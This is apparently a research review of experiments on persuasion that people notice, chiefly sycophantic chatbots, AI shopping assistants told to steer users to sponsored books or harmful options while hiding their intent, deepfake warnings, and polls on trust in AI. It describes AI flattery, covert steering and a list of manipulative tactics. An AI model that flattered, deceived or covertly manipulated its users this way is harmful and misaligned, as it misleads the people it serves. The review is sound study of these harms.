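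The human advisers were less persuasive than the chatbot, but this does not show that people respond differently when a person discloses an interest. Every investor with a human adviser knew about the bonus, so no comparison group had a human adviser with an undisclosed interest.

Other evidence suggests that disclosure may reduce AI's influence. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) describes research by Farmer and Harding in which an explicit profit motive lowered what people would pay for products recommended by AI, relative to those recommended by humans. That would make sense if an admission from a person creates social pressure that a notice from a machine does not. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Greubel and colleagues tested a more specific disclosure than the bank's, with a warning beforehand and a label on each sponsored book,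 but reported that it did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

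## Experiments on persuasion that people see through

Social pressure helps explain why people obey an adviser who is watching them, but not why labels on sponsored books made no significant difference to a chatbot's influence. Another possible explanation is that a message can still have some influence after people discount it.

### What awareness does on average

Marketing researchers often start from the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994. In their account, a person facing an attempt at persuasion draws on what she knows about the subject, the persuader, and persuasion itself, including its usual tactics and motives. Recognising a tactic changes its meaning for her. For example, a customer may feel grateful when a washing-machine salesman says he has given up his lunch hour, but if she recognises the remark as a tactic, she may feel irritated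 and trust him less.

Friestad and Wright call a buyer's response to a sales pitch "coping", which can include resistance but doesn't have to. The buyer may walk out, haggle harder, or buy the product because she wants it. Their model therefore allows for someone who sees through a sales pitch and still buys.

Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi pooled the research on this subject in *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2022) and found that, on average, consumers who recognised an attempt to persuade them responded less favourably to it. In *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003), Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined experiments in which some people learned in advance that a persuasive message was coming. The message generally persuaded these people less than it persuaded people who had no warning. But when researchers asked for opinions after the warning and before the message, warned people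 had sometimes already shifted towards its position, mainly on topics that mattered little to them. Wood and Quinn suggest that these people wanted to avoid looking gullible later.

Inoculation, which William McGuire developed in the 1960s, adds practice to the warning by having people read a weak version of the argument they will meet, along with a rebuttal. John Banas and Stephen Rains (2010) combined 54 tests and found that inoculated people resisted the later message better than people who had received nothing, by 0.43 standard deviations. That means about 67% of inoculated people resist more than the average uninoculated person, compared with 50% if inoculation had no effect. The advantage shrank to 0.22 standard deviations when the comparison was with people who had read only arguments for their existing view. Inoculation worked about as well against new arguments as against those the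 rebuttal had covered, which is useful when nobody can predict what a persuader will say.

Awareness therefore reduces the influence of persuasion on average, but much of that influence remains. Most of these experiments also relied on opinions that people gave after some thought, which can hide a more favourable reaction.

### Flattery that people discount

In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested how people react to flattery they can see through. Participants read a leaflet from a new shop that praised their sense of style and invited them to come and buy something. The shop could not have known how they dressed, and its motive was obvious. Participants marked the shop down for its insincerity when they had time to think, but rated it more favourably when they had to answer quickly.

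Chan and Sengupta concluded that the correction had not replaced the first reaction, and that people held both attitudes at once. The first reaction also had more bearing than the correction on what participants later thought and did. Flattery had less effect on people who had first thought about their own good qualities, which suggests that it works by satisfying a wish to think well of oneself.

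Computers can flatter people in the same way. For *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer that commented on their contributions. One group got neutral comments, a second got praise and believed the computer had assessed their work, and a third got praise after the researchers had told them that the comments had nothing to do with how well they did.

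Compared with people who got neutral comments, those who knew the praise was empty felt better, liked the computer more and thought they had performed better. They responded much like the people who believed the praise. With about 14 people in each group, though, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference between the effects of empty and sincere praise.

People can reasonably enjoy empty praise, just as they enjoy a film. But these participants knew that the comments carried no information about their play, so thinking more highly of their play because of the praise is a mistake.

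### Whether users recognise a flattering chatbot

A chatbot can flatter people more than a leaflet can because it responds to what each user tells it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 AI models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In one test, they gave the models Reddit forum posts whose readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

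The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to approve or to disapprove of their behaviour. After eight exchanges, people with the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those with the disapproving one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. No group talked to a neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people humbler.

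Many of these people do not seem to have noticed the flattery. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants found the approving and disapproving chatbots equally objective. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title as the later article, shows that this finding comes from participants' own descriptions of the chatbots, in which they mentioned objectivity about equally often for both. This is only indirect evidence that they missed the flattery, since someone can call a chatbot fair and still think it was a little too kind.

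*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. Participants worked on problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and interviewers asked whether they had noticed any differences. The vast majority could not tell the two apart. One participant did notice that the sycophantic chatbot "just validated my ideas", but added that "it could have been the way I prompted".

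The wording of the replies helps hide the flattery. One user had told a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, which was a lie, and asked whether this was wrong. The model did not say that the user was right, but attributed the lie to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on Cheng's team, told Stanford that users know models flatter them but not that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". This is compatible with the interviews if people know that models flatter users but miss it in their own conversations, where agreement can feel like a fair verdict. Such users do not apply their general suspicion to the answer they are reading, so they have not kept using a model after noticing manipulation.

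### Telling users about the flattery

In another of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues told 801 people that a reply came from either a person or an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply lower, but the flattery influenced them just as much. However, people who know that a machine wrote a reply may not know that the reply is flattery.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about flattery in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. All 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict with the same approving chatbot. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw a banner that said only that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth group's banner also said that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

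The plain AI notice had no measurable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people less inclined to use the chatbot again. But neither significantly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The explicit warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and the smaller reductions in trust were not much larger. Given the margins of error, the true reduction in that belief could be as large as 0.2, but even that would probably leave most of the influence in place. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, the gap between people who talked to the approving chatbot and those who talked to the disapproving one works out at roughly 0.6 standard deviations, though the disapproving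 chatbot's criticism may have caused part of it.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations. The warnings did not make people feel less understood by the chatbot, and that feeling may be what influences them. People also tend to accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. A user who reads that the chatbot "may" agree with her even when she is wrong can believe the warning and still conclude that she is right this time.

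### Whether users go back

People who had talked to Cheng and colleagues' approving chatbot rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions than people who had talked to the disapproving one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal matters with an approving, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. The topics included ending a friendship and neglecting sleep, where uncritical approval could do some harm.

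People with the approving chatbot felt more understood than the others from the start, and the feeling grew. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people.

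These participants had some idea that the chatbot was on their side. When the researchers asked how much it had validated and challenged them, their answers matched the version they had used. But they may have thought its approval was deserved. Their regular attendance is poor evidence that people return by choice, because the researchers scheduled the 12 conversations and paid a $10 bonus for completing them all, and drop-out rates did not differ significantly between the three chatbots.

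A separate experiment by the same team offers better evidence of preference. In it, 500 people talked briefly with all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% then chose to continue with the approving one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and people who picked the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Some people may therefore knowingly give up objectivity to feel understood, though others may have liked the answers without asking themselves why.

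*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 9.5% of the online discussions it examined expressed serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy, about 10% were positive about it, and only 1.3% described a loss of trust. People who post about a chatbot are not typical users, but the positive posts show that people can recognise flattery and still welcome it.

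### Users who seem to allow for it

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring pattern. They gave each of 1,500 participants ten problems from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of it to share with someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without help.

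The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, the choices of users who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and answers to problems with a correct solution became more accurate. If users had simply absorbed the chatbot's slant, their choices should have moved further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected that result.

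Conlon and Schwardmann argue that users, like the phone customer, expect the bias, so they discount the chatbot's agreement but still use its information. Choices converged more among people who used AI at least once a week, which supports this explanation. Making the chatbot more sycophantic than usual weakened the convergence, presumably because users then discounted its agreement too little. Even then, their choices were not significantly further apart than those of people who had no chatbot.

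But users could have benefited without discounting anything. There were 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, so roughly 38 of every 100 opposed it, and someone who took every argument at face value could still learn from those. Ibrahim and Cheng's chatbots were instructed to take the user's side throughout, and they discussed quarrels in which the user's opinion of himself was at stake. Flattery may do much less harm when the question is about investments than when it is about who should apologise.

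The two groups' findings also seem to conflict on what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, whereas most of the 500 people who tried three chatbots preferred the approving one. But in that test, the researchers had removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, which made it unusually reserved. People may want about as much approval as ordinary chatbots give them.

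### Confessions that viewers know are fake

Someone who is certain that a confession is fabricated should give it no weight as evidence of guilt. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people manage this with deepfakes, which are AI-generated videos of someone saying or doing something they never said or did.

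The first two experiments, with 175 and 275 people, used a video in which a fictional official called John Carter admitted taking a bribe. A comparison group in each saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. In the third experiment, with 223 people, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Before watching, some participants read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Afterwards, all participants rated the person's guilt and explained their answers.

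The table gives the share of people who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason. The last column covers those who had read a warning and said they thought the video was fake.

| Experiment | Confession drowned out | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Warned and thought it fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | 12.0% | Not tested | 53.3% | 53.8% (28 of 52) |
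| 2: bribe | 10.4% | 86.5% | 47.1% | 44.7% (21 of 47) |
| 3: eating meat | Not tested | 87.5% | 56.0% | 50.0% (15 of 30) |

The warning clearly helped, but about half of those who accepted it still relied on the confession. Some of the 47 people in the second experiment had read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. That reminder did not make people more likely to think the video was fake, but it lowered their ratings of guilt.

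Some of these viewers may have been reasoning correctly. Clark and Lewandowsky counted viewers who answered "maybe yes" along with those who were more certain that the video was fake. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the video is fake, and would have put the chance of Carter's guilt at 30% without seeing it. If a real confession would prove his guilt, the chance that he is guilty is 40% plus 60% of 30%, or 58%. "Maybe guilty" is then a sensible answer rather than a failure to discount the video. The figures would be more troubling if they covered only people who were sure that the video was fake.

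Clark and Lewandowsky also caution that some participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot, since they were judging a man in a made-up story by a fake video. Participants' written explanations gave no sign of this, but the researchers do not rule it out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people. The deepfake showed a witness accusing a local politician of a hit-and-run. A warning that the video was fake, and its content therefore probably false, reduced its effect on judgements of guilt but did not remove it. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. The warning and this information together only halved the effect.

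Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in a story. The case had no other suspect, so viewers who rejected the accusation had no one to blame. The comparison group had read nothing that connected the politician with the crash. A viewer might reasonably wonder why anyone would fake an accusation against him, although a fake accusation is weak evidence of guilt.

Using real politicians avoids asking viewers to judge a fake video of an invented person. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers and his colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. One deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who had stormed the Capitol, and another showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, attacking immigrants. Viewers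 found these videos much less believable than genuine ones, but their opinions of both politicians still fell, most of all among supporters. A fact-check made the videos even less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

The harm had largely faded by the end of the week. A low average believability rating also does not show that the people who saw through the video were the ones who changed their minds. The averages could look the same if a minority of viewers believed it and turned sharply against Pelosi.

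A fuller correction may work better. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) reports that homemade political deepfakes gave some people false memories of scandals and in some cases cut their stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. The researchers then explained the deception to participants and, in a follow-up with 300 people, found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories.

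### Failing to discount and choosing to stay

A viewer who is certain that Carter's confession is fake but still thinks him guilty because of it has made an error by his own standards, and would presumably want to correct it if someone pointed it out. But a woman who talks to her chatbot after a bad day because she knows it is always kind to her may see nothing to correct. She is coping in Friestad and Wright's sense, using what she knows about the chatbot to get something she wants from it.

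A person may choose a chatbot for comfort and also come away surer that her sister was to blame for their quarrel, which she did not choose. Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings had a clearer effect on people's intention to return than on their view of the conflict. Information can change whom people decide to talk to, even if it does little to change how the conversation affects their views.

People who fail to discount a message already know what it is, so repeating the warning does little. Keeping the message from reaching them, or changing it, would help more. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest considering the removal of harmful deepfakes, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest chatbots that ask questions and present several points of view before taking a side. If rejecting the message leaves a gap in the story, a better account of what happened may fill it. Where the message's effect fades within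 days, as it largely did for Pelosi and Buma, postponing a decision may also help.

None of this suits someone who has chosen to stay. Taking the chatbot away would deprive her of something she values, and making it blunter might only send her to a kinder one. She needs an alternative that offers similar comfort, and an accurate idea of how the present one harms her. If Jurafsky is right, most users know that the chatbot flatters them but not what the flattery does to them, so even someone who deliberately decides to stay may be misjudging the harm.

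## Experiments in which an AI assistant steers its users

A flattering chatbot agrees with what its user already thinks. Researchers have also set up chatbots to steer users toward a goal, such as buying a particular book, and recorded how many users went along with it and how many noticed. To judge the results, it helps to know how often people follow a chatbot with no such goal.

### How often people follow ordinary advice

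*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of this group said they had followed its advice. The others talked about their hobbies, and 59.5% also reported following advice, because the chatbot made suggestions in those conversations too.

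The researchers had told participants to treat the advice with caution, but most followed it. People did not seem choosier when more was at stake. Over 60% followed advice that was costly or hard to reverse, as did 62% of those with the most serious problems.

These figures are self-reported, and someone who already meant to go to bed earlier can easily count doing so as following advice. The advice was also mostly sound. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were harmful, and a filter blocked them. The trial therefore measures how people treat advice they have little reason to doubt.

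People who trust a chatbot do not always act on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing, and also as more sycophantic. But the donations of those who had talked to the chatbot were no different from those of people who had talked to a person or to nobody. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to their users, cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

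### An early test with two novels

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run in January 2024. In it, 528 people in the UK talked for ten minutes to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4, then said which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy, *Norwegian Wood* or *Kafka on the Shore*. The researchers instructed the assistant to favour one novel subtly, without lying. They told participants that the assistant acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, but not which ones.

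One participant liked fantasy, which suits *Kafka on the Shore*, but the assistant had instructions to promote *Norwegian Wood*. It asked whether the participant was open to new genres. When the participant said yes, it replied, "Given your adventurous spirit, you might find 'Norwegian Wood' particularly compelling".

About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had promoted the other novel, so about 68% chose the novel it promoted, compared with 50% if it had had no influence. Afterwards, 61% said it had tried to influence them, and 96% of these correctly named the novel it had promoted, so few were guessing.

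The steering also worked on people who reported noticing it, so awareness gave limited protection at best. It seems to have worked slightly better on those who did not report noticing it, but that difference could be due to chance.

Werner and colleagues' results call for caution because the researchers asked about steering only after people had chosen, and offered £2 for correct answers. Some people may not have worked out that they had been steered until they were asked. Participants also had little reason to resist, because the purchase was hypothetical and neither novel was the wrong choice.

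### Choosing from a large catalogue

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, reports a larger and more realistic test. In January and February 2026, 2,012 American readers of e-books each picked one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, expecting to receive it. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid people the price instead.)

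A random fifth of the books each person saw counted as sponsored. Sponsored books therefore suited readers no better than the others, and someone unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The remaining three groups talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them to choose a sponsored book. One of these groups also received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, while another had a chatbot that was also instructed to hide its intent.

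After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them decide again.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
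| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Sponsored books became much more popular only when the chatbot argued for them.

The researchers used five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b) and found no significant differences between them. Stronger models have since succeeded these five and the older models that Werner, Luettgau and their colleagues used, so these results may understate what current assistants can do.

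The persuading chatbot rarely made demonstrably false claims. It wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each unsponsored one, praised it more warmly and often linked it to the reader's tastes. It also discouraged people from choosing the unsponsored books, which were 55 percentage points more likely to come with a caveat or warning and 42 points more likely to get a flat description that gave no reason to read them.

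These discouraging descriptions predicted people's choices better than the praise did. But Salvi and colleagues did not control which tactics the chatbot used, so differences between the conversations may explain some of the link. For example, a reader who seemed undecided might have prompted more caveats and also been easier to sway.

When the chatbot hid its intent, it linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes less often and described the alternatives more fully, and the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by 20 percentage points. It still persuaded far more people than the neutral chatbot did.

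### How many people noticed

Fewer than one in four people who used the ordinary persuading chatbot reported any bias, and some of those reports were false alarms. About 11% of people who used the search page or the neutral chatbot reported bias, but they were poor at naming the sponsored books. With the persuading chatbot, 80% of the books people named were sponsored. When the chatbot hid its intent, people were not significantly more likely to report bias than with the neutral chatbot.

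To separate people who never noticed the steering from those who noticed and complied, we need to know how many people both reported steering and chose a promoted book. The published totals set limits on that number. If 61% of people chose a sponsored book and only 22% reported bias, at least 39% chose one without reporting bias. The table gives the ranges calculated this way for both book experiments. The ranges for the two-novel experiment are narrower because the steering had some effect on people who noticed it, but no more than on people who didn't.

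| Chatbot | Chose a promoted book without reporting steering | Reported steering and chose a promoted book |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant promoting one of two novels | 26–37% | 31–42% |
| Persuading chatbot | 39–61% | 0–22% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 16–56% | 0–40% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 26–41% | 0–15% |

Some of these people would have chosen a promoted book anyway, as 27% did with the neutral chatbot. The persuading chatbot raised that share by 34 percentage points. In its group, 22% reported bias, so even if the chatbot swayed all of them, it must also have swayed at least another 12% of the group, who reported none.

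Much of an ordinary persuading chatbot's influence comes from users not noticing the persuasion, so better detection might help. The two-novel experiment has the clearest evidence of people who noticed the steering and still complied. Its participants knew from the start that the assistant worked for a seller, and they had only two books to compare, which probably made the steering easier to spot.

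### Why the warning may have failed

The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but this could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. The warned group also took part about two weeks after the unwarned one, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people learned about the book from the label, but that it did not help them see the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. The later debriefing supports this. When the researchers explained the promotion in full, the warned group's willingness to keep their books fell by about as much as the unwarned groups' did, so the warned group apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

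The labels also left much of the steering unmarked. A reader can discount praise for a book marked "Sponsored", but she has no cue to doubt a lukewarm description of the unmarked book beside it. Sometimes the chatbot even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Readers of paid blog posts made a similar inference, taking the payment as evidence of expertise.

Suspicious readers also had little other information to use, because the researchers asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. A shopper at home could read independent reviews, although many might not bother for a book that costs about $7.

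Other readers may have understood the warning and not minded. Someone can know that a seller is promoting a thriller and still want to read it. They may not have called the chatbot biased, because it had disclosed the promotion. If so, more people knew they were being steered than the 40% who reported bias.

### Keeping a book after learning the truth

In each group with a persuading chatbot, the share of people who kept their book fell by about five percentage points after the debriefing. Most people had already taken the dollar, so the drop was larger as a proportion of those who had first kept their book. With the ordinary persuading chatbot, about 152 of 404 people first kept their book, and 26 of them (17%) gave it up after the debriefing, while five people switched the other way. The proportion who gave it up was probably higher among people who had chosen a sponsored book, because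 those who had chosen an unsponsored one had less reason to reconsider.

Salvi and colleagues take the rest as evidence that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. But keeping the book need not be a mistake. Suppose a reader expects $3 worth of enjoyment from the sponsored book and would have got $4 worth from another that the chatbot talked down. The steering has cost her $1. But the researchers offered her only the sponsored book or a dollar, so she should keep the book, and her decision to do so doesn't show whether she missed a better one.

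A reader who still wanted the book after the debriefing would be making a mistake only if she wanted it for a reason the debriefing had given her cause to doubt. The chatbot often made claims about a book's reputation that had no support in the catalogue, so a reader who wanted the book for its supposed acclaim should have reconsidered. But if she wanted it for its plot, and the chatbot had described the plot accurately, she still had the same reason to read it.

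The steering probably did most readers little harm. The chatbot found five books at a time that matched the reader's request, and one of these was randomly chosen to be sponsored, so even the promoted book was usually a reasonable match. Readers with a persuading chatbot were about as confident as the others that their book suited them. Many participants in every group preferred a dollar to their book, which suggests that they did not care much which book they got. The same tactics could do far more harm if the chatbot were recommending a loan.

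### Hidden aims in advice about money and personal problems

Compliance is harder to defend when following the advice leaves people worse off. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the promoted fund was sometimes worse whatever the market did, and many investors still chose it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested harmful advice on 233 people who imagined making decisions about either money or personal problems.

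Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying more than one needs or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a chatbot. One chatbot was neutral, a second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

| Chatbot | Moved to a harmful option: money | Moved to a harmful option: personal | Mentioned a hidden motive: money | Mentioned a hidden motive: personal |
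|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28% | 13% | 0% | 3% |
| Hidden aim | 61% | 42% | 13% | 8% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 60% | 42% | 29% | 10% |

(The abstract gives the first figure for the neutral chatbot as 36%, which would make the effect on financial decisions smaller but still large.)

Adding the tactics did not lead more people to choose harmful options. Greubel and colleagues likewise told their chatbot which fund to promote but not how to promote it. A company may therefore only need to tell a capable chatbot what to sell for it to steer users.

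Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants about hidden motives, so the last two columns count only people who mentioned them unprompted, and others may also have been suspicious. In the financial decisions, the tactics seem to have made the chatbot's aim more visible without making the chatbot less effective, but the groups were small. The percentages represent about 5 of 38 people without the tactics and 11 of 38 with them.

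Most participants still found the manipulative chatbots helpful. Among the 38 participants whose chatbot used tactics when advising on financial decisions, 79% called it helpful and 29% mentioned a hidden motive, so at least three must have done both. They may have found the advice useful despite the bias, as a customer may with a salesman on commission.

The chatbot's manner may have helped hide its aim. It relied much more on making people feel good than on making them feel guilty, especially when they discussed personal problems. A user who expects manipulation to feel unpleasant could easily miss it.

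### Tactics and changes of belief

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and the UK choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o. They gave the chatbot a harmful hidden aim for some participants, such as getting them to invest more money even at high risk. For others, they gave it a hidden aim meant to benefit the participant, or no hidden aim.

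Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points. That average counts changes in both directions and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief are a better measure, and a harmful aim doubled them. If 30% of people would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds would raise the share to about 46%.

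The researchers gave the manipulative chatbots tactics drawn at random from a list of 17, which they grouped into three families.

| What the tactic works on | Tactics |
|---|---|
| Emotions | Fear, guilt, shame, flattery, anger, hope, pity |
| Attention and thinking | Making users doubt their own perception, presenting one option as the default, stressing gains or losses, suggesting scarcity, asking for a small step first |
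| Social norms | Fear of falling behind others, appeals to authority, popularity, group loyalty, association with admired people |

Many of these tactics also appear in ordinary scams. For example, the small first step resembles the free sign-up that drew one Exeter interviewee into a scheme.

Spotting such tactics was a poor way to tell how much a conversation had changed someone's mind. Shen and colleagues used four existing methods to score the conversations for manipulation, deception or persuasion. Almost none of the scores had a significant link to how much participants' beliefs changed. The exception was a general rating of the chatbot's persuasiveness, which had only a weak link.

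The scores came from GPT-4o, which may have misread some conversations. People also find tactics hard to recognise. When two trained readers labelled the tactic in each of 98 messages, they agreed on only 55%. Even a perfect label would not measure influence, since a well-chosen fact may change more minds than a clumsy appeal to guilt. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. A user who catches a chatbot flattering him may still not know how much of his new enthusiasm for investing came from the conversation.

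## Surveys of distrust and use, and measures of lock-in

In the experiments on steering, researchers chose the chatbot and recruited people to talk to it. Opinion polls cover the AI that people use in their own lives. Polls from 2026 show Americans using it more but trusting it little.

### More use and little trust

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 American adults in March how much of the time they could "trust the information generated by AI". Only 3% said almost all of the time, 18% most of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever. Yet 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025, and the share who had never used AI had fallen from 33% to 27%. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking".

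Trust is low but not clearly falling. On the same question, 22% gave one of the top two answers in Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), and 21% did in 2026. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults, 49% had little or no confidence that information from AI is "reliable and factual", and 9% were extremely or very confident. AP-NORC also reports that confidence has improved somewhat since 2024, while daily use of chatbots has risen from 6% to 11%.

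The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in a year. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports Pew Research Center findings that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier.

The amount of distrust a poll reports also depends on which answers the pollster counts as distrust. Quinnipiac grouped people who trust AI only some of the time with those who hardly ever do, for a total of 76%. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 adults in November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" The most common answer, at 45%, was "some trust". NORC grouped these people with the 5% who had a lot of trust, so only half of respondents counted as distrustful.

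### Whether the same people distrust AI and use it

USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports two national figures from a Census Bureau survey: 35% of respondents said their household used AI to find information, and 14% of people trust that information. These percentages cannot show that the people who distrust AI are the people who use it. For example, a father who distrusts AI and never uses it would count toward the 35% if his daughter used it for homework.

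NORC's survey is more useful because it reports trust separately for more frequent and less frequent users of AI. The last column of the table shows each group's size multiplied by the share of that group with little or no trust.

| Personal use of AI | Share of all adults | Have some or a lot of trust | Use it this often and have little or no trust, as a share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 4% |
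| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 4% |
| Occasionally | 26% | 56% | 11% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 30% |

About 60% of people who distrust AI never use it in their personal lives. Between 8% and 9% of adults distrust it but use it at least weekly. That is more than 20 million Americans, but far fewer than the headline figures suggest. NORC thinks familiarity builds trust, but people who distrust AI may also just avoid it, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

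Even these 20 million may not suspect manipulation. AP-NORC's phrase "reliable and factual" is more likely to make people think about mistakes, and the other trust questions don't mention motives. Quinnipiac came closer when it asked whether the people and organisations leading AI's development represent the respondent's interests. Only 5% said yes, 47% said no and 46% said they did not know enough to answer. Among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 64% said no. But many customers would also say that their electricity supplier doesn't represent their interests, without thinking that it tricks them.

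### Using a tool without believing it

Using AI without trusting it is sensible if people check what it tells them. Suppose a woman needs 20 minutes to answer a question by herself, or five minutes to ask a chatbot and check its answer. If the chatbot is wrong three times in ten and she then does the work herself, she spends 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 minutes on average. It makes sense for her to keep using the chatbot even though she is right not to trust it fully. If she skips the check, she saves more time but accepts a wrong answer three times in ten.

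*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University survey that included 1,163 users of chatbots and similar tools. Of these users, 66% said they cross-checked AI's accuracy against other kinds of sources, and 73% said they followed its recommendations at least sometimes. Since these figures add up to 139%, at least 39% of users must have said both. Between 7% and 34% said they followed recommendations but did not report such checks.

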